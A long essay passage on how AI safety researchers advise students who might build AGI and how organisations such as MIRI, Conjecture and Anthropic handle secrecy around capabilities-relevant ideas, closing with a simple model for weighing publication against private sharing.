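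Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, was more worried about self-deception. In an email from the late 2010s, which a correspondent posted on LessWrong with his permission, Critch objected to telling the public to go into AI so they would be around to make it safe. He expected people who followed this advice to persuade themselves that whatever they worked on was relevant to safety, just as he had seen environmentalists study the roots of an obscure tree and describe this as work on climate change. He also expected companies to fill up with worried employees and look safer than they were.

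But Critch would not discourage an individual worried about AI from doing capabilities research. He would tell them to go to a good graduate school, learn whatever helped them understand safety, and not pretend that their early results were useful to anyone else. In reply, one reader said that some people learn very well but get lost when they have to find their own problem, so students should start producing research early. Another guessed that about 4% of the people in a field choose their problems strategically and make 64% of the important advances. This reader still preferred to let a field grow, since the other 96% would contribute the remaining 36%.

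LessWrong's moderators have to answer many newcomers. One moderator drafted a standard reply for people whose first posts on AI fall short. It recommends about 16 hours of background reading and four hours of thinking about one unanswered question, then posting again. The moderator was happy to lose people who wouldn't put in 20 hours. This tests for effort and basic knowledge of the subject, but a student who hopes to build AGI could easily pass it.

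Of these advisers, tsvibt, who has worked on AGI alignment for about a decade, is the most reluctant. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* tells readers, "I don't especially think you should try to do that." tsvibt argues that stopping capabilities research is more important and that finding ways to increase human intelligence is a better investment. For those who want to try anyway, tsvibt recommends repeatedly inventing complete proposals for safe AGI, working out why each would fail, and questioning ideas as basic as what a value is.

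tsvibt's guide contains almost nothing about training neural networks, so it would be little help to someone who wants to build a better model. Ngo's guide would help that person a great deal. An adviser who is unsure about a student's motives can therefore choose what to teach as well as whether to answer. But many safety jobs require the skills that tsvibt leaves out.

### When an answer reaches people who will build

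In a private email, an adviser can ask about the person's aims and adjust the reading list if a reply shows that they only wanted the technical half. The adviser can't do this for everyone who finds a public answer. This is a good reason to give detailed personal help privately, and to assume that some readers of any public guide will go on to build AI.

Public warnings reach the same mixed audience. In *Request*, a 2023 LessWrong post, Nate Soares asked everyone who was deliberately pushing the frontier of AI to stop. He suggested studying how current systems work instead, preferably alongside people who had promised not to use their findings to build stronger ones. He exempted alignment researchers whose work sometimes advances capabilities as a side effect they regret. One reader asked what the post was for, since everybody who saw it would claim the exemption. Others answered that many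 people think faster progress is good and could easily come across a public post. But one of them agreed that the exemption gave people an excuse to continue.

A job-hunter who had struggled to find a safety job, particularly outside the United States, asked whether the request covered building websites for OpenAI, working on infrastructure for a smaller AI company, or joining a hedge fund that invests in AI. They were advised to build applications of existing AI and avoid the frontier, and not to do web or infrastructure work for a company that advances it. This would let them earn a living but wouldn't bring them much closer to a safety job.

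Someone else suggested that safety organisations should hire as many people as possible to keep them out of capabilities work. Another participant, drawing on conversations in the field, expected people to respond by going into capabilities, hoping to be paid to leave. The person who made the suggestion then proposed paying slightly less than the market rate. An adviser who redirects many students to safety faces a milder form of the same problem, since some of those students will not find jobs there.

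Refusing to advise students can also encourage them to build AGI, because the usual reason for refusing is that AGI will be extremely powerful and may come soon, which some students will find exciting. In one LessWrong exchange, a participant thought this had been a serious problem ten or twenty years earlier, when people who listened to warnings helped bring about modern deep learning. They doubted that it mattered much now, since they thought the people most likely to treat a warning as encouragement rarely advance the field. The other participant still recommended describing harms that nobody, including the builder, would want. For example, "You would lose control of your own system" sounds less like an invitation than "whoever builds this will have enormous power".

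Warning people who already work at frontier companies could do harm, even though they already know that AGI is valuable. A critic of the view that such warnings are harmless pointed out that researchers at these companies have different aims. Someone who combines known methods to gain a few points on a benchmark does less to bring AGI closer than someone who looks for new methods, and much less than someone who is deliberately trying to build AGI. A persuasive account of AGI's power could move a researcher from the first kind of work to the last.

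### The prestige of a recommendation

An adviser who names an employer also lends it some of their own reputation. The longest public argument about this concerns the 80,000 Hours job board, which described its listings as "handpicked" to help readers work on the world's most pressing problems. In 2023 a critic wrote privately to the organisation, objecting that the board listed posts such as product engineering and computer support at OpenAI and Anthropic. The critic guessed that over half the people who saw these listings knew little about the companies' records, and asked for a one-line warning beside each. Months later the organisation had removed one of the jobs but changed little else, and the critic complained in public.

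80,000 Hours replied that a job at one of these companies, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers. The experts it consulted about capabilities roles disagreed with one another about this, so a short job listing could hardly settle the question. Another reader asked whether recommending these jobs made the companies look more ethical, because 80,000 Hours is known for wanting people to do good.

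The dispute grew after Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, accused OpenAI of being manipulative and reckless. The job board's manager answered that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety, and that the job board now listed only security and direct safety roles there. He said that a listing was not an endorsement of the company, and the job board had added links to 80,000 Hours' article on the risks of such jobs. One critic replied that readers would see a listing as an endorsement whatever the staff intended. Others suggested warning readers that other jobs at OpenAI might be harmful, or separating the employers 80,000 Hours endorses from those it only lists.

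The critics are probably right about how most people read a list of recommended jobs, though nobody seems to have measured the effect. 80,000 Hours could test this by showing a warning to a random half of its visitors and comparing how many in each half click through to the application. An individual adviser can solve the problem more easily by adding a sentence that distinguishes the job from the company.

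The adviser can also avoid giving a verdict. *Which AI Safety Org to Join?* tells engineers to look up an organisation on LessWrong, sort the posts about it by date and open the newest two or three. This takes a few minutes and leaves the decision to the engineer, but the forum's biases will affect what the engineer concludes. In *Will working here advance AGI?*, one participant warned that people on LessWrong risked little by calling a company evil and a lot by defending it. Readers might then agree that a company is bad, and its staff might decide that LessWrong isn't worth talking to. Voting had already hidden the comment that recommended working wherever a person would learn most. The site's administrators responded by letting people vote separately on whether a comment was worth reading and whether they agreed with it.

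### Public material and AI tutors

The simplest argument for answering is that students can find the technical material anyway. *The 27 papers*, a LessWrong post, reproduces a list that is supposedly part of the one Sutskever gave Carmack. The list begins with a line-by-line explanation of the transformer and had already circulated on social media for weeks. Whether or not it is genuine, a student who wants to build AGI can download everything on it.

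AI systems now teach the material too. When the question came up on Hacker News, one person suggested asking a language model and put the chance of a correct answer at about 50%. Another pasted in a study plan written by an AI search tool. The 50% estimate is far too low for current models. A system that can lead a quarter of Anthropic's research can also explain a proof to a beginner, set exercises and find the mistake in a program. GabeM writes in *ML Safety Research Advice* that a friend who had never studied computer science joined MATS in 2023, had GPT-4 write most of the code for their experiments, and did very well.

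This argument justifies sending a reading list better than it justifies full help, because a stranger couldn't get the equivalent of a year's mentoring from a website. As AI takes over the coding, a human adviser mainly contributes judgment about which experiments are worth running, along with contacts and a good reference. Those are still scarce, and Ngo considered a shortage of mentors the main constraint on alignment research.

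The main reason to answer undecided students is that an adviser is more likely to affect their view of the danger of AI than their technical skill. Safety reading is as easy to find as machine learning courses, so if an adviser's reply makes no difference to what students learn about neural networks, it might make no difference to what they learn about the danger either. But a student who wants to learn machine learning will look for a course, and may never think to look for arguments about losing control of AI.

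Personal advice may also influence people in a way that the same words on a website would not. For 28 years, one participant in *Will working here advance AGI?* kept seeing doctors whose advice they knew was bad, as long as the doctors ordered the tests and drugs they asked for. The participant stopped after noticing that the advice changed their behavior even when they had recognised it as bad from the start, and used this to argue against working among people with dangerous goals. If other people are affected in the same way, that is also a reason to believe that a respected researcher's reply can change what a student does.

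### Who listens to warnings

Warnings against capabilities research are more likely to affect people who worry about its dangers, because people who are indifferent wouldn't ask for advice. Someone once asked in an online discussion whether to do a doctorate in machine learning, given that it might involve capabilities research. The answer was that, if it did, the student should at least choose something unimportant. A LessWrong commenter thought this was bad advice, because years of deliberately avoiding important ideas would stunt the student and barely affect the field.

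*Devil's Advocate*, a reply to Soares's request, generalizes this into an argument about warning conscientious people away from a harmful field. If few others have the necessary skills, the warnings slow progress, and if the field is very small, they may stop it altogether. But if the field already has enough people to keep going, it continues with a less conscientious workforce. The post puts AI in this last group and encourages thoughtful people to join the strongest companies.

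A public warning against capabilities work could slow progress but leave a smaller share of careful people in the field. Suppose 6,000 people would otherwise enter capabilities work, and 1,200 of them are especially careful. The warning persuades half of the careful people and 5% of the rest to do something else. This leaves 600 careful people and 4,560 others, so the careful share falls from 20% to about 12%. The workforce shrinks by 14%, which slows progress by about 4% if a 1% change in the number of researchers changes the rate of progress by 0.3%. Over ten years, that is a delay of about five months. But if companies replace everyone who stayed away with people who are not especially careful, there is no delay and the careful share falls to 10%.

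Whether this trade is bad depends on what careful employees achieve. One reply to *Devil's Advocate* said that adding them makes sense only if the company has a fair chance of getting AGI right, and that Soares thought it had almost none. Another said that being thoughtful and conscientious doesn't help anyone align an AI but only makes people less willing to build one, and that staff who won't build AI will lose their jobs. The second reply goes too far, because a careful engineer may investigate a worrying result that a colleague would ignore, and Google's staff once helped end a military contract. Still, few newcomers will have that much influence, and some will become less worried after they join.

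The selection effect mainly affects public warnings aimed at students. A warning addressed to voters or governments doesn't depend on who volunteers to follow it, because any resulting law would also bind companies whose staff aren't worried. An adviser answering one email can also avoid much of the problem, by reassuring a student who has read about the danger and feels guilty about learning to train a small model, and warning a talented student who has never thought about it.

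For most people who ask, the best reply is probably to point them to safety work and also answer the technical question. This gives committed students what they need and gives undecided students a reason to choose safety. If the student is an ordinary engineer who was going to build AGI anyway, the answer brings AGI about two minutes closer. The case for refusing is much stronger when an unusually able person has a concrete plan to build AGI and wants personal help, such as an introduction to investors.

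### Declining and misleading

An adviser who declines to help a student leaves them free to ask elsewhere, while one who misleads them, for instance by recommending a course the adviser knows is useless, tries to prevent that. An adviser can also mislead by staying silent. Ngo observes that people from physics and mathematics often think they must study theory for a long time before they can do research in deep learning. An adviser who wanted to slow such a student down could leave the mistake uncorrected, and the student might lose a year.

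Deliberately poor advice would hurt committed students as well as future builders, since the adviser can't tell them apart. Students could also easily detect it by asking any competent AI tutor how much mathematics a beginner needs. Those who found out would have good reason to distrust everything else the adviser had said, including the warnings about AGI.

Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera who works on AGI safety, has a similar worry about hostility. He imagines a safety advocate accusing a capabilities researcher of hastening the apocalypse. The researcher tells the advocate to go away, and from then on rejects better arguments because they sound like that first one. Byrnes wants safety researchers to treat such people as future allies and explain the danger patiently. He thinks they can be blunter with someone who already accepts the danger. He also opposes sabotaging capabilities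 research, partly because a movement that sabotages its enemies would attract the wrong kind of people. His objection also applies to deliberately giving a student bad advice, which is a small act of sabotage.

Declining also has a drawback, especially if the adviser gives no reason. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Sutskever was asked how people might build computers that learn properly. His company says superintelligence is within reach, but he avoided the question, and the writer took this as a sign that he had no answer. It is hard for an outsider to tell whether someone in his position is keeping a secret or has nothing to say. Stating the reason removes most of this ambiguity. A student who hears "I know some good ways to learn this, but I don't want to help speed up AI" may be annoyed, but will know why the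 adviser declined.

Some replies fall between declining to advise a student and misleading them. One LessWrong user often gives friends the best case for whichever side of an argument they have neglected. This works with curious people, but the user sometimes ends up defending a view they think is false, which confuses everyone. An adviser who argues for safety work to balance a student's enthusiasm risks the same confusion unless they also say what they believe.

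Vague advice is another borderline case. In the guide's section for mentors, tsvibt recommends keeping advice to motivated students as abstract as possible, so that they have room to find new ways of thinking. tsvibt explains this reason and warns readers at the start of the guide that its advice is not a consensus view and comes without evidence. Another adviser could give identical advice to hold back useful skills, but would be deceiving the student by letting them believe that nothing better was available.

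Redirecting can be dishonest too, if the adviser recommends safety work as the quickest way into a frontier company and hopes that the student will change their mind along the way. tsvibt wants people who find the hard problems too demanding to say so plainly, rather than take a loosely related job and persuade themselves that it helps. Students can be just as frank with their advisers, but only if an honest answer doesn't automatically disqualify them from getting advice. Someone who admits to being undecided, or to wanting to build AGI, gives the adviser a chance to argue with them. If advisers help only those who say they are committed to safety, ambitious students will learn to say it, and advisers will no longer know what those students actually want.

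## Which technical ideas do researchers keep private, and does it help?

A student's reading list contains only published work, but researchers also have to decide what to do with their own unpublished ideas that could make AI stronger. The safety community calls such an idea an infohazard, meaning information that could do harm by spreading. The word is confusing because it can also mean information that hurts the person who hears it. LessWrong's *Information Hazards*, a page that collects posts on the subject, lists a 2022 objection by Yudkowsky to using the word in the first sense, and some writers say "exfohazard" instead.

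### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its results private. Nate Soares announced this "nondisclosed-by-default" policy in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018). A result would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly chose to release it, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

MIRI was looking for clear concepts in areas where nobody could yet state the problem precisely. Soares thought it very hard to predict what such concepts would lead to. Interval arithmetic, for example, replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. This makes results more trustworthy but no faster, so MIRI could safely publish a theory of this kind. Knowing probability theory isn't enough to write a program that recognises cats, but researchers relied on it to work out how. If MIRI's theory were more like probability theory, publishing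 it might speed up AI years later. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind it would find, so it preferred to wait before publishing, possibly for a very long time.

Soares also believed that secrecy helped people think. Researchers who expected to publish were avoiding whole areas of thought because they hadn't yet checked whether ideas there might be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. The policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and consider the risks of sharing it more widely later. The evidence for this benefit comes only from the researchers themselves, but the benefit is plausible.

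MIRI expected keeping its research private to have substantial drawbacks. It would be harder to attract and judge recruits, get criticism from outsiders and persuade donors that its work deserved support. Other researchers might waste time rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Soares still expected privacy to speed up research on balance. He also accepted that the danger of speeding up AI was smaller if AGI was near, since a new theory would have little time to influence how people built it.

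In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called MIRI's decision to keep most of its research private useful because others could learn from its consequences. Soares wrote in December 2020 that MIRI's research push, begun in 2017, had largely failed. MIRI (2024) concluded that research had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster, and turned to informing policymakers and the public. Secrecy may have contributed to the failure, or the problem may simply have been too hard. Outsiders haven't seen most of what MIRI tried, so they can't easily tell which, and they have not been able to learn much from the decision.

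A reader of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* who was trying to judge the organisation's past work asked for at least the number of hours spent on any project too dangerous to describe. A MIRI employee replied that fear of speeding up AI was the reason for the original policy of keeping work private, but not for the lack of a complete list of outputs and spending.

### Three levels at Conjecture

Conjecture, a start-up founded to work on alignment, published much more detailed rules in July 2022. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) begins with a calculation of how likely a group is to keep its secrets. If each of *n* people keeps every secret with probability *p*, the chance that nobody leaks is *p*^*n*. For 30 people, this is 74% if each is 99% reliable, 21% at 95% and 4% at 90%. Conjecture therefore kept secrets from most of its own staff and assigned every project one of three levels of secrecy.

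| Level | Who may know | Who must agree before it becomes more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Everyone on the project, and the coordinator |
| Private | Particular groups, such as all of Conjecture or another safety organisation | Everyone on the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Already fully open |

At Conjecture, any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities started as secret. The coordinator, chief executive Connor Leahy, knew every secret and could veto adding someone to the list of people who knew it. Staff shared secrets by word of mouth where possible. They could say that they were working on something secret, but no more. If someone asked whether they were hiding things, they were supposed to admit it and explain why. Anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior managers, would lose their job,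 though an honest mistake was forgivable.

Besides protecting inventions, the policy barred staff from revealing that Conjecture was using, or even interested in, a published technique for training networks faster, since this would draw attention to the technique. Geoffrey Irving's hint to DeepMind about OpenAI's larger models suggests that this precaution was reasonable. But Conjecture also acknowledged that nearly all ideas are useful only for stimulating other people's thinking, and that these benefit nobody if they stay hidden.

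### Secrecy at companies with something to sell

Anthropic has described a looser system, in which no area of research is automatically safe to publish. It weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and sends difficult cases to formal review. In 2023 it said it rarely published capabilities work because of that risk. The same year, Demis Hassabis suggested that the AI industry's habit of publishing openly might have to end.

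An AI company would have reason to keep such work private even if nobody feared AGI, because its rivals could use it. By 2026 this was affecting safety research too. In the comments on *What just happened?*, Sam Marks says he publishes less of his work on scalable oversight than he used to. Some of it applies familiar methods to Anthropic's own systems and would interest few people, and some would reveal how the company trains its models. Some also makes the models more valuable, and to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who want to win the commercial race or who worry about helping competitors speed up.

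Marks considers this a possible warning sign. He asks himself whether it would be good for every AI developer to have a result. If so, he probably isn't working on it just to put Anthropic ahead. He would like a rule requiring companies to spend a substantial share of their computing power on research that they publish. Ngo thinks the work itself makes publishing difficult, as it would for the weapons designers in his First World War comparison. Outsiders can't tell which of a company's secrets protect the world and which only protect its sales, and employees may not always know either.

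### Attempts at a rule for everyone

In September 2020, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked for a policy covering the whole field. ArnoldIT's *Infohazards* (2020) quotes her argument that if AI is dangerous, research into AI might be dangerous too. One respondent wanted the wider machine-learning community to help write any guidelines, since much of the research was theirs. Kosoy replied that she wanted rules for alignment researchers' own work, and that the wider AI community was exactly who she wanted to keep things from. Another participant suggested starting with a simple page of resources, including the names of trusted people who would give advice in confidence.

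No common policy seems to have followed. Two years later, Conjecture thanked Kosoy for her comments on its own rules and observed that few people had tried to turn the discussion into something an organisation could follow. According to Leake's *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024), there was still no established way to share sensitive ideas privately by May 2024.

Leake wanted nearly all AI research to stay among trusted alignment researchers. Far more people and money go into capabilities than into alignment, and alignment is harder, so Leake thought almost any insight would help capabilities more. Leake also rejected the excuse that an idea is already public, because raising an idea from, say, 85% to 87% of the attention it could get still does some harm.

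One reply was that the best researchers can't do their best thinking in an atmosphere of paranoid secrecy. Another was that ideas alone are worth little, because every field produces too many of them and researchers ignore those without strong evidence. The valuable knowledge is which ideas are right. This is a good defence of sharing speculative ideas, but it doesn't cover tested results. A third reply made that exception, advising anyone who had found a cheap way to improve training, and confirmed it in small or medium-sized experiments, to think again before publishing.

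Ruthenis (2023), in *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, considers what to do when people disagree about which ideas are dangerous. Suppose Alice tells Bob an idea that she considers dangerous and he considers trivial. If Bob and everyone else feel free to repeat such ideas, the truly dangerous ones will leak, no matter whose view of the danger is right, or people will learn to confide only in those who already agree with them. Ruthenis therefore argues that Bob should keep quiet even if he thinks Alice is wrong.

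Taken literally, this rule would let a stranger stop Bob from ever mentioning birds by declaring them dangerous. It therefore makes an exception if Bob already knew the idea or later discovers it through his own research. Alice can then talk to Bob safely, because telling him something never makes him more likely to spread it. One commenter proposed adding a time limit, so that if Bob would have found the idea by himself within a week, he has to keep quiet only for that week.

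Another commenter feared that the rule would stop people from discussing Alice's research whenever some third person thought it dangerous. Ruthenis clarified that only the view of the person who told them counts, which makes the rule close to the ordinary one for keeping a friend's secret. The escape clause is the hardest part to apply honestly, because nobody can say with confidence when they would have thought of an idea they have already heard. Alice's idea may also influence Bob's research without his noticing, and he may later believe that he found it alone.

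### Ideas that people held back

The best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a language model to write out its reasoning before answering. According to *What just happened?*, a researcher called Janus knew of the technique more than a year before it became widely used, but did not publicise it much for fear of speeding up AI. Google researchers published an influential paper on it in January 2022.

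The second case is Jan Kulveit's group in Prague. At a retreat in early 2023, its members discussed three ideas that they did not write up. The first was that language models had nowhere to work through their thoughts, as a person can with pen and paper. The second was that models would do more in a harness, which is software that lets a model use tools and take many steps in a row. The third was an explanation of why models were bad at long tasks and what might help, which Kulveit still considers broadly correct.

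Others already had one of these ideas and soon had the other. Google's paper was a year old when Kulveit's group met, so companies would have learned little from reading that models need somewhere to think. Auto-GPT, a harness that anyone could download, became popular that spring. Keeping those two ideas private probably delayed AI by weeks at most, if at all. Withholding the group's explanation of why models failed at long tasks may have mattered more, but nobody can check this without seeing the explanation.

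Janus may have delayed one technique by as much as a year, though the delay to AI as a whole was certainly much smaller. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, more than two and a half years after Google's paper, so the model evidently needed other things too. One commenter on *What just happened?* guessed that having an idea is only a small part of making an advance. Another replied that this is true of most ideas because most are bad, but not of the right ones.

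Besides giving up a few blog posts, Kulveit's group spent the following years on the theory of agents made up of other agents, when it could have worked on getting more out of existing models. That choice of subject probably did more to avoid speeding up AI than keeping quiet about three ideas did.

These examples probably make secrecy look less effective than it is. Researchers who withhold an idea don't talk freely about it until someone else has published it. If a researcher has hidden a powerful idea for ten years and nobody else has found it, the idea won't appear in any discussion of whether secrecy works.

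### Who gets credit for saying nothing

Kulveit complained that nobody rewards restraint, which prompted several suggestions. Ngo agreed that the wider field rarely gives such credit, but thought small communities could, because their members can notice who turned down a job or left a paper unwritten. He expected groups that credit restraint to achieve more of their aims in the long run. In the comments, he mentioned that Jaan Tallinn gave money to some overlooked critics to recognize their contributions. A donor could do the same for researchers who held something back.

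Someone else proposed that researchers publish cryptographic hashes of their dangerous ideas. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a text. It reveals nothing useful about the text, but anyone who later sees the text can confirm that it matches. A researcher could publish the hash of an idea in 2026 and reveal the idea once others had discovered it. One person had considered doing this for their own ideas, but found that proving an idea was good would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. Researchers would also have to reveal every idea in the end, including the bad ones, because otherwise someone could publish hashes of a hundred vague guesses and reveal only the two that came true.

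A third suggestion was to blame people for harm instead of rewarding restraint, much as a government taxes pollution. Restraint is hard to reward because everyone refrains from countless things and anyone can claim they chose not to publish something, while a harmful publication is visible. But blaming people for harm would not have helped a group like Kulveit's, which needed money and staff at the time. Its funding has improved since 2026 and it is now growing fairly fast, though Kulveit doesn't think this changes the general point.

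### What secrecy does to judgment

Beren Millidge, who worked at Conjecture, joined the alignment community convinced that infohazards were important but came to oppose strong secrecy norms, mainly because hidden ideas get no criticism. Millidge often heard people describe an idea as extremely dangerous, then later learned that it had been in the published literature for years, with mixed results. People who think they have found a dangerous idea also have little reason to search the literature, since they don't plan to use the idea. Many apparent gaps in the literature are things that doctoral students tried without success and couldn't publish.

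Secrets confer status, which makes these mistakes worse. Someone who claims to have a dangerous idea appears brilliant and responsible, and nobody can challenge the claim without hearing the idea. Inside an organisation, access to secrets becomes a sign of rank. A manager can defend any decision by citing reasons too dangerous to share, and can use secrecy rules to isolate staff or threaten whistleblowers. Conjecture's rules gave some protection because they applied to senior managers and required decisions about leaks to be open to those who already knew the secret. But they had the chief executive decide whether a leak was deliberate, unless he was the one accused.

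Millidge would call something an infohazard only if it meets four conditions:

1. Strong evidence shows that it advances capabilities by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS.
2. It works in real AI systems at large scale.
3. The machine-learning community doesn't already know it.
4. It helps only capabilities and has no use in safety.

One objection to the second condition was that if AGI requires a new approach, the first version may perform badly for years because other parts are still missing, just as the first rockets would have looked useless beside aeroplanes. A theory of how the brain learns could be an important step toward AGI without improving any present system. On this view, it also matters who shares the idea, because people will notice a famous researcher who releases working code but ignore an unknown person who names the right approach, just as they ignore all the others who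 name wrong ones.

Another problem with the second condition is that someone has to test an idea to learn whether it works at scale, and the test is itself capabilities work. If the test succeeds, the researcher knows something far more dangerous than the untested idea. A reasonable compromise is to search the literature thoroughly and ask one knowledgeable person in confidence. This would catch most of the false alarms Millidge describes without anyone having to train a model.

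Millidge's experience at Conjecture seems to contradict MIRI's report that privacy helped people think, but the two organisations had different policies. MIRI's kept conversations among colleagues private from outsiders, while Conjecture's also restricted what colleagues could tell one another. Researchers can think freely in a closed group if its members talk openly with each other, but they have a harder time if they can't ask a colleague whether an idea is any good.

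### What a newcomer loses

Secrecy is hardest on people who don't yet know others in the field. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, points out that the small circles that share private drafts usually exclude newcomers. Newcomers who keep their own work private also lose the most obvious way to get an employer's attention.

A student can reproduce a published experiment and may find a mistake in it, but has to take a secret result on trust. Someone who wants to try an approach like MIRI's can't look up in detail what it attempted after 2018 and why it failed, and may spend two years repeating it. MIRI would reply that its early notes were too confused to help outsiders. That may be true, but even a short list of failed approaches could save a student a lot of time.

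Secrecy does the most harm to tools, because they improve through use. A comment quoted under *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* compares software for examining neural networks with early cars and guns, which became good through thousands of small changes. A closed group could make progress in interpretability if it depends on one great insight, but secrecy would prevent most of the progress if it depends on software that everyone who trains models uses and helps to improve.

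Secrecy norms also make beginners afraid of their own work. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, often meets unmentored newcomers who are very worried that their first project will advance capabilities. He thinks they should relax. Hobbhahn and Chan give similar advice and tell anyone who is still worried to ask a more senior researcher. A newcomer with no contacts may struggle to find one, which is another reason to set up the list of confidential advisers that someone proposed in 2020.

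Soares suggests a middle way, a network of interpretability researchers from many organisations who share everything with one another and promise not to use it to build stronger AI. Newcomers could join by making the same promise. But by Conjecture's arithmetic, a network large enough to be useful is likely to leak. With 200 members who are each 99% reliable, the chance that nobody leaks is only 13%. To raise this to 90%, each member would have to be about 99.95% reliable. The network might still delay the spread of an idea, but its members should assume that a really valuable one will get out.

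### Publishing in stages

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend choosing an audience based on the risk. The smallest audience is a few trusted people who receive a private draft. A post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum reaches more people, an unusually large share of whom care about alignment. A public preprint reaches more still, and a paper at a major conference reaches the widest audience, most of whom care more about capabilities. A forum post can still reach the whole field if a social media thread about it becomes popular.

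They would at first share basic insights into how networks work only within the smallest circle, while a paper that finds one more example of a known mechanism could be shared with anyone. They also thought detection methods, such as probes, carried less risk, but that judgment looks weaker since Goodfire used probes to provide rewards for training. They would also keep some tests for deception private so that companies can't train their models to pass them.

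In 2023 the strongest argument for publishing interpretability research was that it had done little to improve capabilities. Commenters on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* knew of no improvement inspired by interpretability that had lasted in the largest models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* now argues that years of studying attention, the part of a transformer that compares words, have led to numerous fundamental improvements. This shows that understanding a network can help people improve it, but not that safety researchers caused the gains, because much of the research was informal and was often meant to improve models.

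One researcher they consulted, Stephen Casper, thinks that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it at all. Nanda largely agrees, and cares more about which projects people choose than about what they publish. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* suggests studying what a model values, because that will mostly produce findings useful for alignment, while researchers who explore networks in general will find whatever is easiest to find, and most of that will help capabilities. Others replied that a narrow search misses problems nobody has thought of yet.

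### Working through one decision

Suppose a researcher has found a better way to read a model's internal activity, and can publish it, share it with a trusted circle or tell nobody. Aird (2020), in *Information hazards*, offers a quick test of whether such a choice needs much thought, based on how potent the information is and how rare it would be if the researcher kept quiet. If it is weak, or others are about to publish it anyway, the researcher needn't worry much. Otherwise, three estimates are needed:

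- *g*, the percentage by which the idea makes safety researchers more productive
- *s*, the percentage by which it speeds up capabilities
- *t*, the time until someone else publishes it

If *N* people work on safety, publishing now gives them the idea for an extra time *t*, which is worth *N* × *g* × *t* of additional work. It also brings AGI closer by *s* × *t*, so they lose *N* × *s* × *t* of working time. A weight *w* on the loss again allows for any further damage from faster AI. The value of publishing is then

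*N* × *t* × (*g* − *w* × *s*)

As an illustration, suppose that publishing an idea would make 1,000 safety researchers 2% more productive and capabilities advance 0.5% faster, and that someone else would publish it in a year anyway. Publishing now would gain 20 researcher-years of safety work, but AGI would come about 1.8 days sooner, which would lose 5 researcher-years. Sharing the idea privately might reach 30% of the safety researchers, with a 10% chance that it leaks to everyone immediately. The expected gain would then be 7.4 researcher-years and the expected loss 0.5.

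| Weight on faster AI | Publish | Share privately | Tell nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 6.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 5.9 | 0 |
| 10 | −30 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 20 | −80 | −2.6 | 0 |

Publishing is best if the harm of faster AI is given a weight of up to 2.8, and private sharing is best from there to about 15. Leake's advice to say nothing unless there is a trusted group to tell makes sense only for someone who considers faster AI extremely harmful, or for an idea with little use in safety. A trick that made training 2% more effective but helped safety researchers by only 0.1% would gain 1 researcher-year and lose 20, and even sharing it privately would do more harm than good.

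The time until someone else publishes multiplies gains and losses equally, so it affects the size of the advantage but not which choice is best. At a weight of 3, private sharing beats publishing by 0.9 researcher-years if the idea would otherwise stay hidden for a year. If someone else will publish it in a month, the advantage shrinks to about four weeks of one person's work, and maintaining the access lists could easily take longer than that.

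The same method applies to the larger trade in the comment on tools. Its writer would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could by then look inside their models fairly easily. With 1,000 safety researchers, losing six months means losing 500 researcher-years of work. At a weight of 1, the tools would offset this loss if they made those researchers 10% more productive for all five years. That seems possible for good tools, though at a weight of 3 the gain would have to be 30%.

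The least reliable estimate is usually *s*. Most ideas don't advance capabilities, but a few advance them a great deal, so an estimate of 0.5% might mean a 1% chance of making progress 50% faster. Someone who has safely published five minor results has therefore learned little about the risk of publishing a major one. This is a reason to share first with a small circle, because researchers can still publish later. But in the example, at a weight of 1, each month of private sharing loses about two-thirds of a researcher-year compared with publishing, so the circle should agree at the start on what it wants to find out and when it will decide whether to publish.
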